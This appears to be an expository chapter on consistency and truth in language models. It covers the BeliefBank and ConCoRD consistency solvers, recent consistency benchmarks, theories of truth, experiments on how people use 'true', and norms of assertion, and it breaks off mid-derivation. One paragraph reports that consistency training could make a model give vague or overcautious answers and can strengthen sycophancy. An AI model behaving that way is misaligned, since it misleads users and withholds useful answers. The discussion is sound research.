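*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied weighted MaxSAT to Macaw, a question-answering language model. Macaw's answers had included that oxygen is colourless, that oxygen is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. The system stored Macaw's yes-or-no answers in a memory, each weighted by Macaw's confidence in it. After each batch of questions, a solver searched for the best set of beliefs and changed the stored answers to match. The constraints were weighted too, so the solver could violate them by incurring a penalty.

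The researchers took 2,612 constraints from existing databases of common knowledge, including "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". They tested the system on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system accepts falsehoods or rejects truths. Macaw alone scored 69.3. The solver raised the score to 85.8 and consistency with the constraints from about 72 to about 95 per cent. The score reached 86.6 when the researchers also gave Macaw relevant earlier answers before asking a new question.

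Macaw's errors were well suited to this method. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true sentences, but only about 54 per cent of the sentences it accepted were true. It accepted, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. When it accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver kept "plant" because it fitted other answers, such as "a pine is a tree". But the solver also changed the correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Macaw had accepted that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak constraints based on such answers together outweighed a strong one.

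Much of the gain in accuracy came from outside Macaw. Kassner and colleagues checked by hand that rules of the form "if X is a dog, then …" were factually correct, and set the constraint weights using questions with known answers. They also added reverse rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or …", partly because without them, calling every sentence false would have been consistent.

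Collecting constraints by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a second neural network to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The paper's system, ConCoRD, gives a solver these estimates along with the language model's candidate answers and their probabilities. In one example, the language model's most probable answer is "Tbilisi" for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. The second network detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to "Kabul". With different probabilities, the solver could have kept "Tbilisi" for Afghanistan and changed the correct answer for Georgia.

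On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of one version of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914, and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With the hand-collected constraints instead, consistency was higher, at 0.934, but accuracy was lower, with an F1 of 0.862. These results are not directly comparable with those of the BeliefBank experiment, because the starting scores differ. ConCoRD also raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a system that answers questions about images, from 0.656 to 0.706.

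Mitchell and colleagues also tried adding outside information. A language model's top answer to a question about Australia's first capital was "Canberra". They added a sentence saying that Melbourne was the initial capital after federation in 1901, and required the solver to treat it as true. The answer changed to "Melbourne". The solver made the answer consistent with the added sentence, and the answer was correct because that sentence was true.

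### Measuring and training consistency since 2025

More recent language models still contradict themselves. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests models on orderings in time, space and kinship, where "A comes before B" and "B comes before C" entail "A comes before C". Models with 7 to 16 billion parameters were often inconsistent. The stronger o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 were more consistent, but not perfectly so.

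*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on 350 basic questions and four reformulations of each. In one basic question, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and the model must say whether the ground is wet. A reformulation replaces the first premise with the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the basic questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 got all five right in 86.6 per cent of cases, and o4-mini in 96.9 per cent.

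Gu and Chen call this second figure "family consistency", but it also measures accuracy. A model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would be consistent but would fail. Requiring five correct answers makes small error rates look large, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would pass only 59 per cent of the time.

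Requiring correct answers exposes errors that a test of consistency alone can miss. When Gu and Chen set GPT-5.4 to reason for longer, its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92 to 20 per cent. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. A system that always gave this answer would get full marks on a test of consistency alone, because it would never contradict itself.

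Researchers disagree about how well consistency predicts correctness. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) measures how much answers change when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. Across 16 language models and six benchmarks, more stable answers were more likely to be correct. But *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) finds that models that use a concept more consistently across related contexts tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

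These findings are compatible because the two works measure different kinds of consistency. An answer that changes with the wording is probably poorly supported, so instability is a useful warning. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* examines systems in which a language model also judges or revises its own work. If the model misunderstands a concept in the same way when writing and when judging, it will approve its own mistake. The result compares different language models, and it is an open question whether the same pattern holds across concepts within a single model.

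Developers can also train for consistency directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes LoCo-LMs, a 2025 method that trains a language model to give higher probability to beliefs that obey supplied logical constraints. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general version. A function $\phi$ compares a language model's answers to related questions, and is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if not. One form of training maximizes

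$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ scores individual answers against data or rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is the average consistency score, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

In their example, a language model learns that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". It should then reject statements that contradict this, such as one placing the Meiji era in Japan's feudal period. But the belief is false, because four emperors have reigned after Meiji. A model that followed it consistently would have to deny that Hirohito was emperor. $\phi$ would reward that denial, so any pressure towards the truth has to come from $\mathcal{L}$.

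Pres and colleagues recommend combining the two terms for a related reason. A language model trained only on $\phi$ could avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overcautious answers. They also cite a 2026 finding that consistency training can strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in language models built to study that tendency. They do not argue for perfect consistency, and they call it an open question when consistency training makes a language model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid.

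### Whether a language model ought to be consistent

People who notice that they hold contradictory beliefs normally think they should change something. Philosophers call the requirement to avoid such contradictions a coherence norm. It may have exceptions, since the lottery and preface paradoxes suggest that beliefs can each be reasonable even when they cannot all be true. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it.

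Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an imagined scene is not. Pretraining adjusts a language model's internal states to predict text, so even if those states represent the world, they succeed whenever they improve the predictions. The text is inconsistent, since some documents name Canberra as Australia's capital and others name Sydney. A pretrained model that reflects both has learned what it was supposed to learn, so its inconsistency violates no norm. Human beliefs are different, they argue, because people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

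Post-training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, the internal states gain a second purpose, which is to be true. They may then count as beliefs, in which case the coherence norm applies, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. The authors think that carefully selecting true training text, or connecting the model to the world through a camera, could have the same effect. They acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, so raters who share a misconception would give the language model a reason to be consistent with it.

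The norm also covers degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues define a language model's confidence in a proposition $p$ as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)},$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability it gives to replies such as "yes" when asked whether $p$ is the case, and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies such as "no". If "yes" and its equivalents get 0.6, "no" and its equivalents get 0.2, and evasive replies get the rest, then $cr(p)$ is 0.75.

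They use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show that these confidences should obey the laws of probability. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Suppose a language model gives 0.7 both to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and to its negation. Exactly one of these is true, so the model scores $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$ either way. Giving 0.5 to each would score 0.50 either way, which is less inaccurate. Joyce proved that for any confidences that break the laws of probability, some others that obey them are more accurate whichever propositions are true.

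The standard of truth therefore gives a reason to avoid incoherent confidences in a language model, but coherent confidences can be much less accurate. Assigning 0.1 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.9 to its negation obeys the laws of probability, but the total squared error is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$, nearly three times the 0.58 that results from incoherently assigning 0.7 to both.

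It is hard to tell how well language models meet these norms. A model that contradicts itself may be incoherent, or it may be reproducing a contradiction in its training text. Developers cannot rule out the second explanation because there is far too much text to check. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment that trained a new language model on partly artificial text with a known amount of inconsistency. The model's probabilities tracked the inconsistency in the text. But when the researchers used existing methods to change one of its beliefs, its other beliefs did not adjust as the laws of probability require.

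## Truth in ordinary statements

People ask language models questions in ordinary English, where nobody has stipulated what each word stands for. Philosophers have several theories of truth for such statements besides the coherence theory, but these are not all about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* distinguishes the word "true" from the concept people use when they think about truth, and both from the property that all true statements have and false ones lack. Theories of different things can both be right, just as a lexicographer's account of the word "water" and a chemist's account of water can.

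Suppose a language model outputs "Stress causes stomach ulcers," and a grader has to mark the statement true or false. The theories differ greatly in how much they help the grader decide.

### Correspondence

On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. To grade a statement about what causes ulcers, the grader should therefore find out what causes them, by examining patients or relying on people who have. A textbook or a stored answer is only a record of the fact, and the statement may be true even if the record contradicts it.

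W. V. Quine objected that facts add nothing to this account. The world contains stomachs, bacteria and anxious people, but we speak of "the fact that bacteria cause ulcers" only because we already accept the sentence, so "it corresponds to a fact" means no more than "it is true". A correspondence theorist can reply by explaining truth without facts, through what words refer to, as Field hoped to. That requires a theory of reference, and Ernest Sosa has pointed out that philosophers still lack a satisfactory one.

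Trenton Merricks raises another difficulty, which is that the statement "hobbits do not exist" is true, but no existing thing seems to make it true. One answer is that everything that exists, taken together, makes it true, since none of it is a hobbit. A grader can judge whether the statement is true without settling this question.

### Deflationism

Frank Ramsey observed in the 1920s that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" just means that Caesar was murdered. Deflationists conclude that truth has no hidden nature to discover. They think we need the word "true" mainly for sentences such as "Everything the witness said is true", which lets a speaker endorse claims without repeating them or even knowing what they were. According to Paul Horwich, the word gets its meaning from our readiness to accept every instance of a pattern much like Tarski's T-sentences:

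The proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*.

Under deflationism, the proposition that stress causes stomach ulcers is true if and only if stress causes stomach ulcers. This helps a grader mark the statement only if they already know what causes ulcers. Deflationism explains the word "true" but provides no test of which statements are true. Deflationists don't regard this as a fault, because they consider the causes of ulcers a question for medicine.

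Michael Dummett objected that deflationism leaves out the point of the word "true". Someone could learn which chess positions count as wins without learning that players try to win, and likewise could learn when to call statements true without learning that speakers aim at truth. Deflationists reply that this aim amounts to a very long list of rules, such as asserting that grass is green only if grass is green, and that lemons are yellow only if lemons are yellow. The word "true" lets us state the whole list at once. This explains how we can state the aim, but the reason for having it must come from elsewhere, such as the harm that false beliefs do.

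### Pragmatism

Pragmatists explain truth through inquiry or through how people use the word "true". In one account, based on C. S. Peirce's work, a belief is true if ideal inquirers, ideally placed to judge it, would rationally accept it. Nobody can consult such inquirers, so the grader has to use the best current research and be ready to change the mark if that research changes.

Sosa objects that the account may be circular. It defines truth through rationality and justification, which we would naturally explain by saying that they lead to truth. A pragmatist could instead list the methods of good inquiry, such as controlled trials and repeated measurement. But it is hard to explain, without mentioning truth, why the list includes trials and not astrology. The coin that nobody looks at raises a similar problem. An ideally placed inquirer would have looked, but what that inquirer would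 have seen depends on how the coin landed.

According to 3:16 AM's *Is Base-Jumping Wrong?*, Huw Price holds that languages have "true" and "false" so that speakers can press one another towards a useful kind of agreement. Richard Rorty went further and said that "true" merely commends a statement. Sosa replies with the sentence "If what Barry said about Susan is true, she will come to the dinner party". Someone who believes this is using the concept of truth but is not commending anything Barry said. A grader who marked statements as true whenever they seemed commendable would be measuring approval, which is already a problem when developers train language models on human preferences.

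### Pluralism and primitivism

Pluralists think that statements on different subjects can be true in different ways. "Stress causes stomach ulcers" would have to correspond to what happens in people's bodies, whereas "Manslaughter is a felony" might be true because it fits a body of law. On this view, a grader should first decide what kind of statement it is, and then look at patients, statutes or proofs. This is sensible advice, but pluralism raises a puzzle about statements that mix subjects. If "17 is prime" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" are true in different ways, it is unclear in which way "17 is prime and Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. Michael Lynch, a pluralist, replies that there is a single property of truth, which different properties "manifest" in different subjects, so the combined statement can be true because both parts are.

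Primitivists think that nobody can analyse truth in more basic terms. Gottlob Frege argued for this roughly as follows. Suppose we define truth as having some characteristic C, such as correspondence to a fact. To find out whether the ulcer statement is true, the grader must find out whether it has C. Frege thought this meant finding out whether it is *true* that the statement has C. By the definition, the grader must then check whether this second claim has C, and so on without end.

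Frege's regress depends on the step from "the statement has C" to "it is true that the statement has C". The two are equivalent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the grader need not check the second before the first. To learn whether a statement corresponds to a fact, the grader needs to know what the statement is, what correspondence is, and whether there is a suitable fact. Frege's argument therefore fails unless he can show that the grader must make the judgment about truth first.

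Bertrand Russell also held this view for a time, and in 1904 he compared true and false propositions to red and white roses. He soon gave it up, partly because it made the difference between truth and falsehood mysterious. Donald Davidson later replied that we should expect this of our most elementary concepts. We can still describe how truth is connected with meaning and belief without defining it in simpler terms. Davidson also thought Tarski had proved truth indefinable, but Tarski's theorem is about particular formal languages and does not settle whether the general concept has a definition. Primitivism gives the grader no new method. The grader could apply the concept of truth without defining it, as people sort roses by colour without defining "red", but would have to rely on ordinary ways of finding out about ulcers.

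### Hard statements

All these theories work fairly well for "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Many statements are harder to mark as true or false because they have no truth value, they are true only relative to something the speaker left out, or their truth is hard to discover.

Whether "France is hexagonal" is true depends on an unstated standard of precision, which the grader can usually infer from the question. J. L. Austin thought the statement was good enough for a general but not for a geographer. He called it a rough description, but he went too far in concluding that it is neither true nor false. If the standard is that six straight lines should follow the borders to within a hundred kilometres or so, we can check the statement against a map, and by a surveyor's standard it is plainly false. People may also adjust the standard to the speaker. Beltrama and Schwarz (2022), in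 *From identity to interpretation*, asked people to judge imprecise statements containing numbers, and found that they were stricter with speakers known for looseness.

Dates and places are easier to supply. "The parliament of Australia sits in Melbourne" was true in 1920 and is false now. Philosophers disagree about whether the proposition changed its truth value or the sentence now expresses a different proposition, but the grader needs the date either way. Dates matter for language models because much of their training text was true when it was written but may no longer be.

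"Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories and false as a claim about the residents of Victorian London. A grader who knows that the question is about the stories can settle it by reading them. But if no story implies anything about Holmes's blood type, "Holmes had type O blood" has no truth value even within the fiction, and more research would not help.

"Chocolate is tasty" leaves out whose taste counts. On one view, it is the speaker's. Relativists such as John MacFarlane say it is the taste of whoever assesses the statement, so two people can assess it differently without either being mistaken. Moruzzi (2018), in *Truth relativism and Evans' challenge*, objects that this makes it unclear what a speaker should do to achieve the goal of an assertion, since the same assertion can be correct for one assessor and incorrect for another. A language model has never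 eaten chocolate, so the grader cannot easily appeal to the speaker's taste. The grader should instead ask whether most people like chocolate, which can be checked with a survey.

Vague words make a statement's truth unclear only in borderline cases. "Most American states allow this" is true if 45 of the 50 do and false if 10 do. If 26 do, some people will accept the statement and others will say that "most" requires a clearer majority. Some philosophers think such borderline statements lack a truth value, while others think "most" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. The dispute makes little difference to grading, because a language model can state that 26 states allow it, and there is no further fact to report.

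Philosophers also disagree about predictions. On a view often attributed to Aristotle, "It will rain in Canberra tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. Another view is that it already has a truth value, but that the value is hard to know. Everyday speech favours the second view, since after a wet day we say that the forecaster was right, as if the forecast had been true when it was made. On either view, a grader can check the prediction a day later.

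Philosophers disagree about which of the three problems applies to moral claims. Moral realists hold that "Eating meat is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so the difficulty is finding out which. Relativists say that it is true or false only relative to a moral code. Expressivists hold that a person who says it expresses an attitude, which is neither true nor false, but they have to explain sentences such as "If eating meat is wrong, so is fishing", which someone can say without disapproving of either. A deflationist can call a moral claim true as easily as any other, because "It is true that eating meat is wrong" just repeats the claim. In the University of Connecticut's *Speaking Truth*, Lynch says that aiming at truth matters as much for values as in science, although it is messier. Even if he is right, a grader who marks a moral claim true or false takes a moral position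 as well as checking a fact.

One statement can have several of these problems. "Raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment" leaves out details, and even with those details it is still hard to check, because economists have to estimate what employment would have been without the rise.

### What people mean by "true"

Human raters mark many of the answers that developers use to train and test language models. Few of these raters have read any philosophy, so it matters whether they call a statement true because it fits reality or because it fits the speaker's evidence.

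In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed about 300 people, asking questions such as what all true things have in common. The answers varied widely, and no view dominated. Philosophers still dispute what his surveys show, and Asay has challenged Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski's reading of them. Also, people may be bad at defining words they use well.

Barnard and Ulatowski ran their own experiment in 2013, with participants recruited online. Some read about Anna, who calculates that 30 + 55 = 85, and others about Bruno, who says that his freshly painted house is blue. Everyone then rated the statement "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.63 among those who read about the house and 2.81 among those who read about the sum. This suggests that people connect truth with the world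 more readily for houses than for arithmetic. However, both averages are close to the midpoint, and participants were still rating a theory of truth.

*Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth* (Reuter and Brun, 2022) asked participants whether particular answers were true. In one story, Maria, a watch collector who bought a 1990 Rolex a few years ago, tells a friend that she has it in her safe. She then opens the safe and finds that a burglar has taken it. In another, Jill told Robert that she would go to a party, so he says that she is there, but she has changed her plans. Correspondence theorists, about half of the philosophers in a survey the paper cites, would expect everybody to call both answers false. But of the 91 participants, 56.8 per cent of those who read about Maria and 59.6 per cent of those who read about Robert called the answer true.

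In a second experiment, with 94 participants, the speakers gave answers that matched reality but not what they had learned earlier. Maria forgets buying the watch and says she doesn't have it, which is correct only because it was stolen in the burglary. 54.2 per cent called her answer false, but in the matching party story 65.2 per cent called Robert's answer true.

Participants who called Maria's answer true may have meant that she was truthful, or not lying. To test this, Reuter and Brun first asked some people whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge. Everyone said yes, and 51.1 per cent then called her answer true, compared with 71.1 per cent of those who were not asked this first. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that some people confuse truth with truthfulness. Others explained that the answer was true given the information Maria had. Reuter and Brun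 conclude that "true" can mean either that a statement corresponds to the facts or that it coheres with the speaker's beliefs. The explanations fit at least as well with the view that these participants called an answer true when it was reasonable.

Some people might always use one meaning of "true" and the rest always use the other. *The Ambiguity of ‘True’ in English, German, and Chinese* (Reuter, 2024) tested this by giving each participant two stories. In one, Tom told Maria he would go to a party, so she says he is there, but he isn't. In the other, Jennifer gives a wrong formula for sugar, which she learned from her father.

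| Participants | Called Maria's answer true | Called Jennifer's answer true |
|---|---|---|
| 79 English speakers | 47% | 13% |
| 80 German speakers | 51% | 13% |
| 79 Mandarin speakers living outside China | 72% | 30% |

Another 80 English speakers read about a stolen laboratory device and a wrong distance to a galaxy, with similar results. Altogether, 58 of the 159 English speakers called the everyday answer true and the scientific one false, so the same person can apply "true" in both ways. Reuter suggests that the subject, the stakes or the reliability of the source might explain the difference. The stories don't show which explanation is right, but reliability is a good candidate, since Tom is a more reliable source on his own plans than Jennifer's father is on sugar.

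The wording of the question turns out to matter a great deal. Ricciardi and Reuter (2025), in *Truth and perspective*, used the party story and a similar one about a man who was supposed to be in Boston. Ricciardi and Reuter gave each participant one of six questions, and analysed the answers of 435 people who had passed checks that they knew the facts and thought the speaker justified:

| Question, as worded for the party story | Answered yes |
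|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

About 76 per cent of those who answered yes said they had taken the speaker's perspective, compared with 16 per cent of those who answered no. Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations: "true" may have two meanings, it may always involve somebody's perspective, people may adopt the speaker's perspective out of charity, or they may confuse "true" with "truthful". The results do not show which is correct.

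These results do count against Reuter's earlier suggestion that "It is true that Tom is at the party" itself has two readings, at least in a case like this. His experiments had asked only about Maria's answer. But the 3 per cent figure does not prove that people have correspondence in mind. As Reuter and Brun had already noted, readers know that Tom stayed away, so the claim fits neither reality nor the readers' own beliefs. The figure does show that hardly anyone accepts a claim as true merely because someone else had good evidence for it.

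The speakers in these stories were all human. *Moore perspective-taking* (2026), a set of six experiments with 600 participants, offers a little evidence about machines. People found remarks like "It is raining, but I don't think that" about equally odd whether they came from a person or from ChatGPT. If raters also take a chatbot's perspective as they take Maria's, then raters asked "Is the chatbot's answer true?" could give it credit for repeating an outdated source, and "Is it true that Tom is at the party?" would be the safer question.

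Wyatt and Ulatowski, in *Looking across languages*, treat ordinary beliefs about truth as preliminary evidence about the nature of truth, because people use them successfully to choose sources and judge what others say. They accept that philosophical or scientific arguments can override this evidence. Reuter and Brun advise people to avoid the word "true" where it could mislead, and to say instead that Maria's answer was coherent with what she knew, but that the watch was not in the safe. A grader could likewise record separately whether an answer fits the facts and whether it fits the evidence the language model had.

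## When a factual claim is reasonable

Whether a claim is reasonable depends on the available evidence and what the claim will be used for, whereas its truth depends on neither. In 1970 a doctor could reasonably tell a patient that stress causes stomach ulcers, because the textbooks supported it, but a doctor who says so today is ignoring decades of research on bacteria. Evidence that is good enough for one purpose may also be too weak for another. For example, a forecast of dry weather may be enough for choosing a coat but not for taking the roof off a house.

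New evidence can also cancel old evidence completely. Suppose a departure board makes it 99 per cent likely that a flight leaves from gate 24. If a loudspeaker then announces a move to gate 30, gate 24 becomes very unlikely, even though the board hasn't changed. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, points out that however probable the evidence makes a claim, if it is less than certain, some further information would reduce its probability to zero.

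The available evidence includes what a speaker could easily have found out. A traveller who never looks at the board has seen nothing that contradicts a hunch about gate 30, but the hunch is unreasonable if the board is ten metres away. The evidence available to a language model depends partly on its tools. An out-of-date answer may be the best a model could give from its training text, but it is unreasonable if the model had a search tool and did not use it.

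### Three norms of assertion

The pragmatist John Dewey proposed a standard of this kind in 1938. He called what a successful inquiry achieves "warranted assertibility" rather than "belief" or "knowledge", and he expected later inquiries to revise earlier results. Philosophers now ask what condition a speaker must meet before flatly asserting something, and they call the proposed conditions norms of assertion.

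Timothy Williamson's norm is that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists the main observations in its favour:

- "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, even though it could be true. If people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half conveyed.
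- Hearers can challenge almost any assertion by asking "How do you know?" The speaker can retreat to "I think so", but cannot acceptably reply "I never said I knew".
- Someone who is asked whether the shop is open may answer "I don't know", although the question was about the shop.

Williamson argues that the knowledge norm partly defines assertion, as the rules of chess define chess, and that it best explains these observations. A critic can therefore accept all the observations but explain them differently.

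Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, proposes the norm that assertions should be true. He argues that people can properly assert things they don't know, mainly using predictions as examples. He combines the truth norm with the conversational norms that govern all speech to explain why "How do you know?" is a fair question. A speaker who aims at truth needs evidence, even if the norm doesn't mention knowledge. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, give the usual objection that people shouldn't assert something they have merely guessed. Weiner's norm allows a correct guess, so the fault must lie in the speaker's lack of care.

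Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that an assertion only has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe. In one of her cases, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she says, so on the usual view she doesn't know it, but she seems to be doing her job properly. Some defenders of the knowledge norm reply that she does know it. Lackey's norm doesn't require actual belief, so it might apply to a language model even if the model has no beliefs.

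The norms disagree about lottery tickets and about careful speakers with misleading evidence. In *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, DeRose (1996) imagines a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. Before the speaker hears the result, it seems wrong to say flatly "Your ticket is a loser", although "It's probably a loser" is fine. Williamson can explain this by saying that the speaker doesn't know the ticket is a loser. Weiner and Lackey need another explanation. According to McGlynn (2008), Lackey adds a second norm against assertions that the speaker should expect to mislead. This could cover the lottery, since a hearer would probably assume that the speaker had inside information.

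A careful traveller reads the departure board correctly and tells a stranger that the flight leaves from gate 24. The board is wrong, but the traveller had no reason to doubt it.

| Norm | "Your ticket is a loser", when it is | "Gate 24", from the misled traveller | A correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you know | breaks the norm | breaks the norm | breaks the norm |
| Assert only what is true | allowed | breaks the norm | allowed |
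| Assert only what is reasonable to believe | allowed | allowed | breaks the norm |

Defenders of the knowledge norm say that the traveller broke it but has a good excuse, because he reasonably thought he knew the gate. They add that people need an excuse only when they have broken a norm. Critics answer that this creates two kinds of propriety when one would be enough. Assertion may also have no special norm. According to *no norm of assertion*, Williamson offers little or no direct argument that assertion has its own norm, and some philosophers think that general principles of rationality and cooperation are enough without one.

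### Which norm people apply

Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, tested these norms with two short stories. In the first, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. Some participants read that she still does, and others that she has switched to a German one. Participants then judged whether Bob, if asked, should say that Jill drives an American car. Even when this was false, 80 per cent of Americans, 75 per cent of Germans and 83 per cent of Japanese participants said yes.

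In the second story, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. At least 96 per cent of participants in each country accepted his answer when he had found the flight in the departure list, but between 2 and 12 per cent did when he had only a hunch.

Kneer concludes that speakers need good reasons for what they assert, but not knowledge or truth. The second result is very clear. The first is less certain, because all the German participants who read the true version said that Bob should make the claim, while three quarters of those who read the false version did. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since asking what Bob should say encourages readers to take his point of view. Wording had a large effect on whether people called Maria's answer about the party true.

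Kneer and Marsili review the wider research in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and find no expectation that speakers assert only truths. But *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* defends a norm requiring truth, with two new experiments. It challenges the assumption that people judge false assertions to be as well justified as true ones, all else being equal. If people judge false assertions to be less justified, a norm requiring justification may make truth matter indirectly.

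### The lottery and preface paradoxes

A natural rule is that a claim is reasonable if its probability on the evidence is high enough. Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this conflicts with another plausible rule, stated in *Closure*, that it is rational to accept whatever follows logically from claims one rationally accepts. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which should be high enough if anything short of certainty is. The first rule therefore makes it reasonable to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. The second rule then makes it reasonable to accept that every ticket will lose, but we know that one will win.

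David Makinson found a similar paradox in 1964, as a graduate student reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. In the preface, its author acknowledged that errors must remain. The author presumably believed each statement in the book, but also believed that at least one was false. Those beliefs can't all be true, yet the author seems rational. Makinson published the paradox in 1965, and unlike Kyburg's, it doesn't need any numbers.

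But numbers help to show how quickly the problem arises. Suppose a language model writes a report of 200 claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The probability that they are all true is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018.$$

Each claim in the report can be reasonable even though it is unreasonable to say "Every claim here is true", since on average four of them will be false. "At least one claim here is false" has a probability of about 0.982, slightly higher than that of any claim in the report, so anyone who accepts claims that are 98 per cent likely should accept it too. The 200 claims and this statement are then all reasonable but jointly unsatisfiable.

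Checking for consistency is not much use here. If no smaller group of the claims conflicts, any 200 of the 201 statements can be true together, so a program would have to examine all 201 at once to find the contradiction. Removing one claim at random would restore consistency, but the remaining 199 would have less than a 2 per cent chance of all being true.

The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If all 200 came from a single document and were either all right or all wrong, the chance that every one was true would be 98 per cent. A language model's errors are likely to be partly correlated, so the chance may lie between that and the figure for independent claims.

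### Replies to the paradoxes

Kyburg's own solution was to give up the rule that one may always combine reasonable claims. He joked that people who insist on it suffer from "conjunctivitis". Makinson adds that combining a few claims is fairly safe, because the possible loss has a limit. Writing $\text{imp}(x)$ for the probability that $x$ is false,

$$\text{imp}(x \text{ and } y) = \text{imp}(x) + \text{imp}(y) - \text{imp}(x \text{ or } y).$$

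The last term cannot be negative, so the chance of error in the combined claim is at most the sum of the two separate chances. Two claims that are each 98 per cent likely are at least 96 per cent likely to be true together, and ten are at least 80 per cent likely. For fifty, the lower bound is zero. Makinson compares combining claims to compressing a digital image, which does little harm if the image starts out sharp and isn't compressed too often.

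In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but Makinson argues that this is dangerous only when someone combines enough of the beliefs to reach the contradiction. He would tolerate a known inconsistency only if it involves many beliefs and would be hard to remove. The textbook writer could delete the admission of error, but that would be overconfident, or cut every doubtful statement and end up with a very thin book. The best course is to keep rechecking until the effort outweighs the benefit. This reasoning does not justify a language model's output that Tbilisi is the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan, because the conflict involves few beliefs and an atlas would settle it.

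Another solution is to replace outright belief with degrees of belief. Someone can be 99.9999 per cent sure that each ticket will lose and completely sure that one will win without breaking any law of probability. Frank Ramsey made a similar suggestion in 1929, when he wrote that we contradict ourselves if we say several things and also say that one of them is false, but that we can be nearly certain of each and nearly certain that one is false. Degrees of belief remove the contradiction from what a person thinks, but they don't determine when a person or a language model should state something outright.

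The last solution is to accept only what is certain. Nobody is certain that a particular ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox does not arise. Kyburg replied that this standard would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Jason Stanley has proposed certainty as a norm of assertion, partly because "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds as odd as the version about knowledge. DeRose's lottery is a problem for this proposal, since he finds "It's quite certain that it's a loser" acceptable but not the flat statement. The knowledge norm also blocks the lottery paradox, since nobody knows that a particular ticket will lose. It is less useful to the textbook's author, who should leave out the false statements but can't tell which they are.

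### How stakes move the threshold

Makinson says that no particular probability is the right cut-off for accepting a claim, but that the costs and benefits can be a reason to set it higher or lower. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit $b$ if the claim is true and does harm $h$ if it is false, while not acting changes nothing. If $p$ is the probability of the claim, acting is better on average when $pb$ is greater than $(1-p)h$, which means that

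$$p > \frac{h}{h+b}.$$

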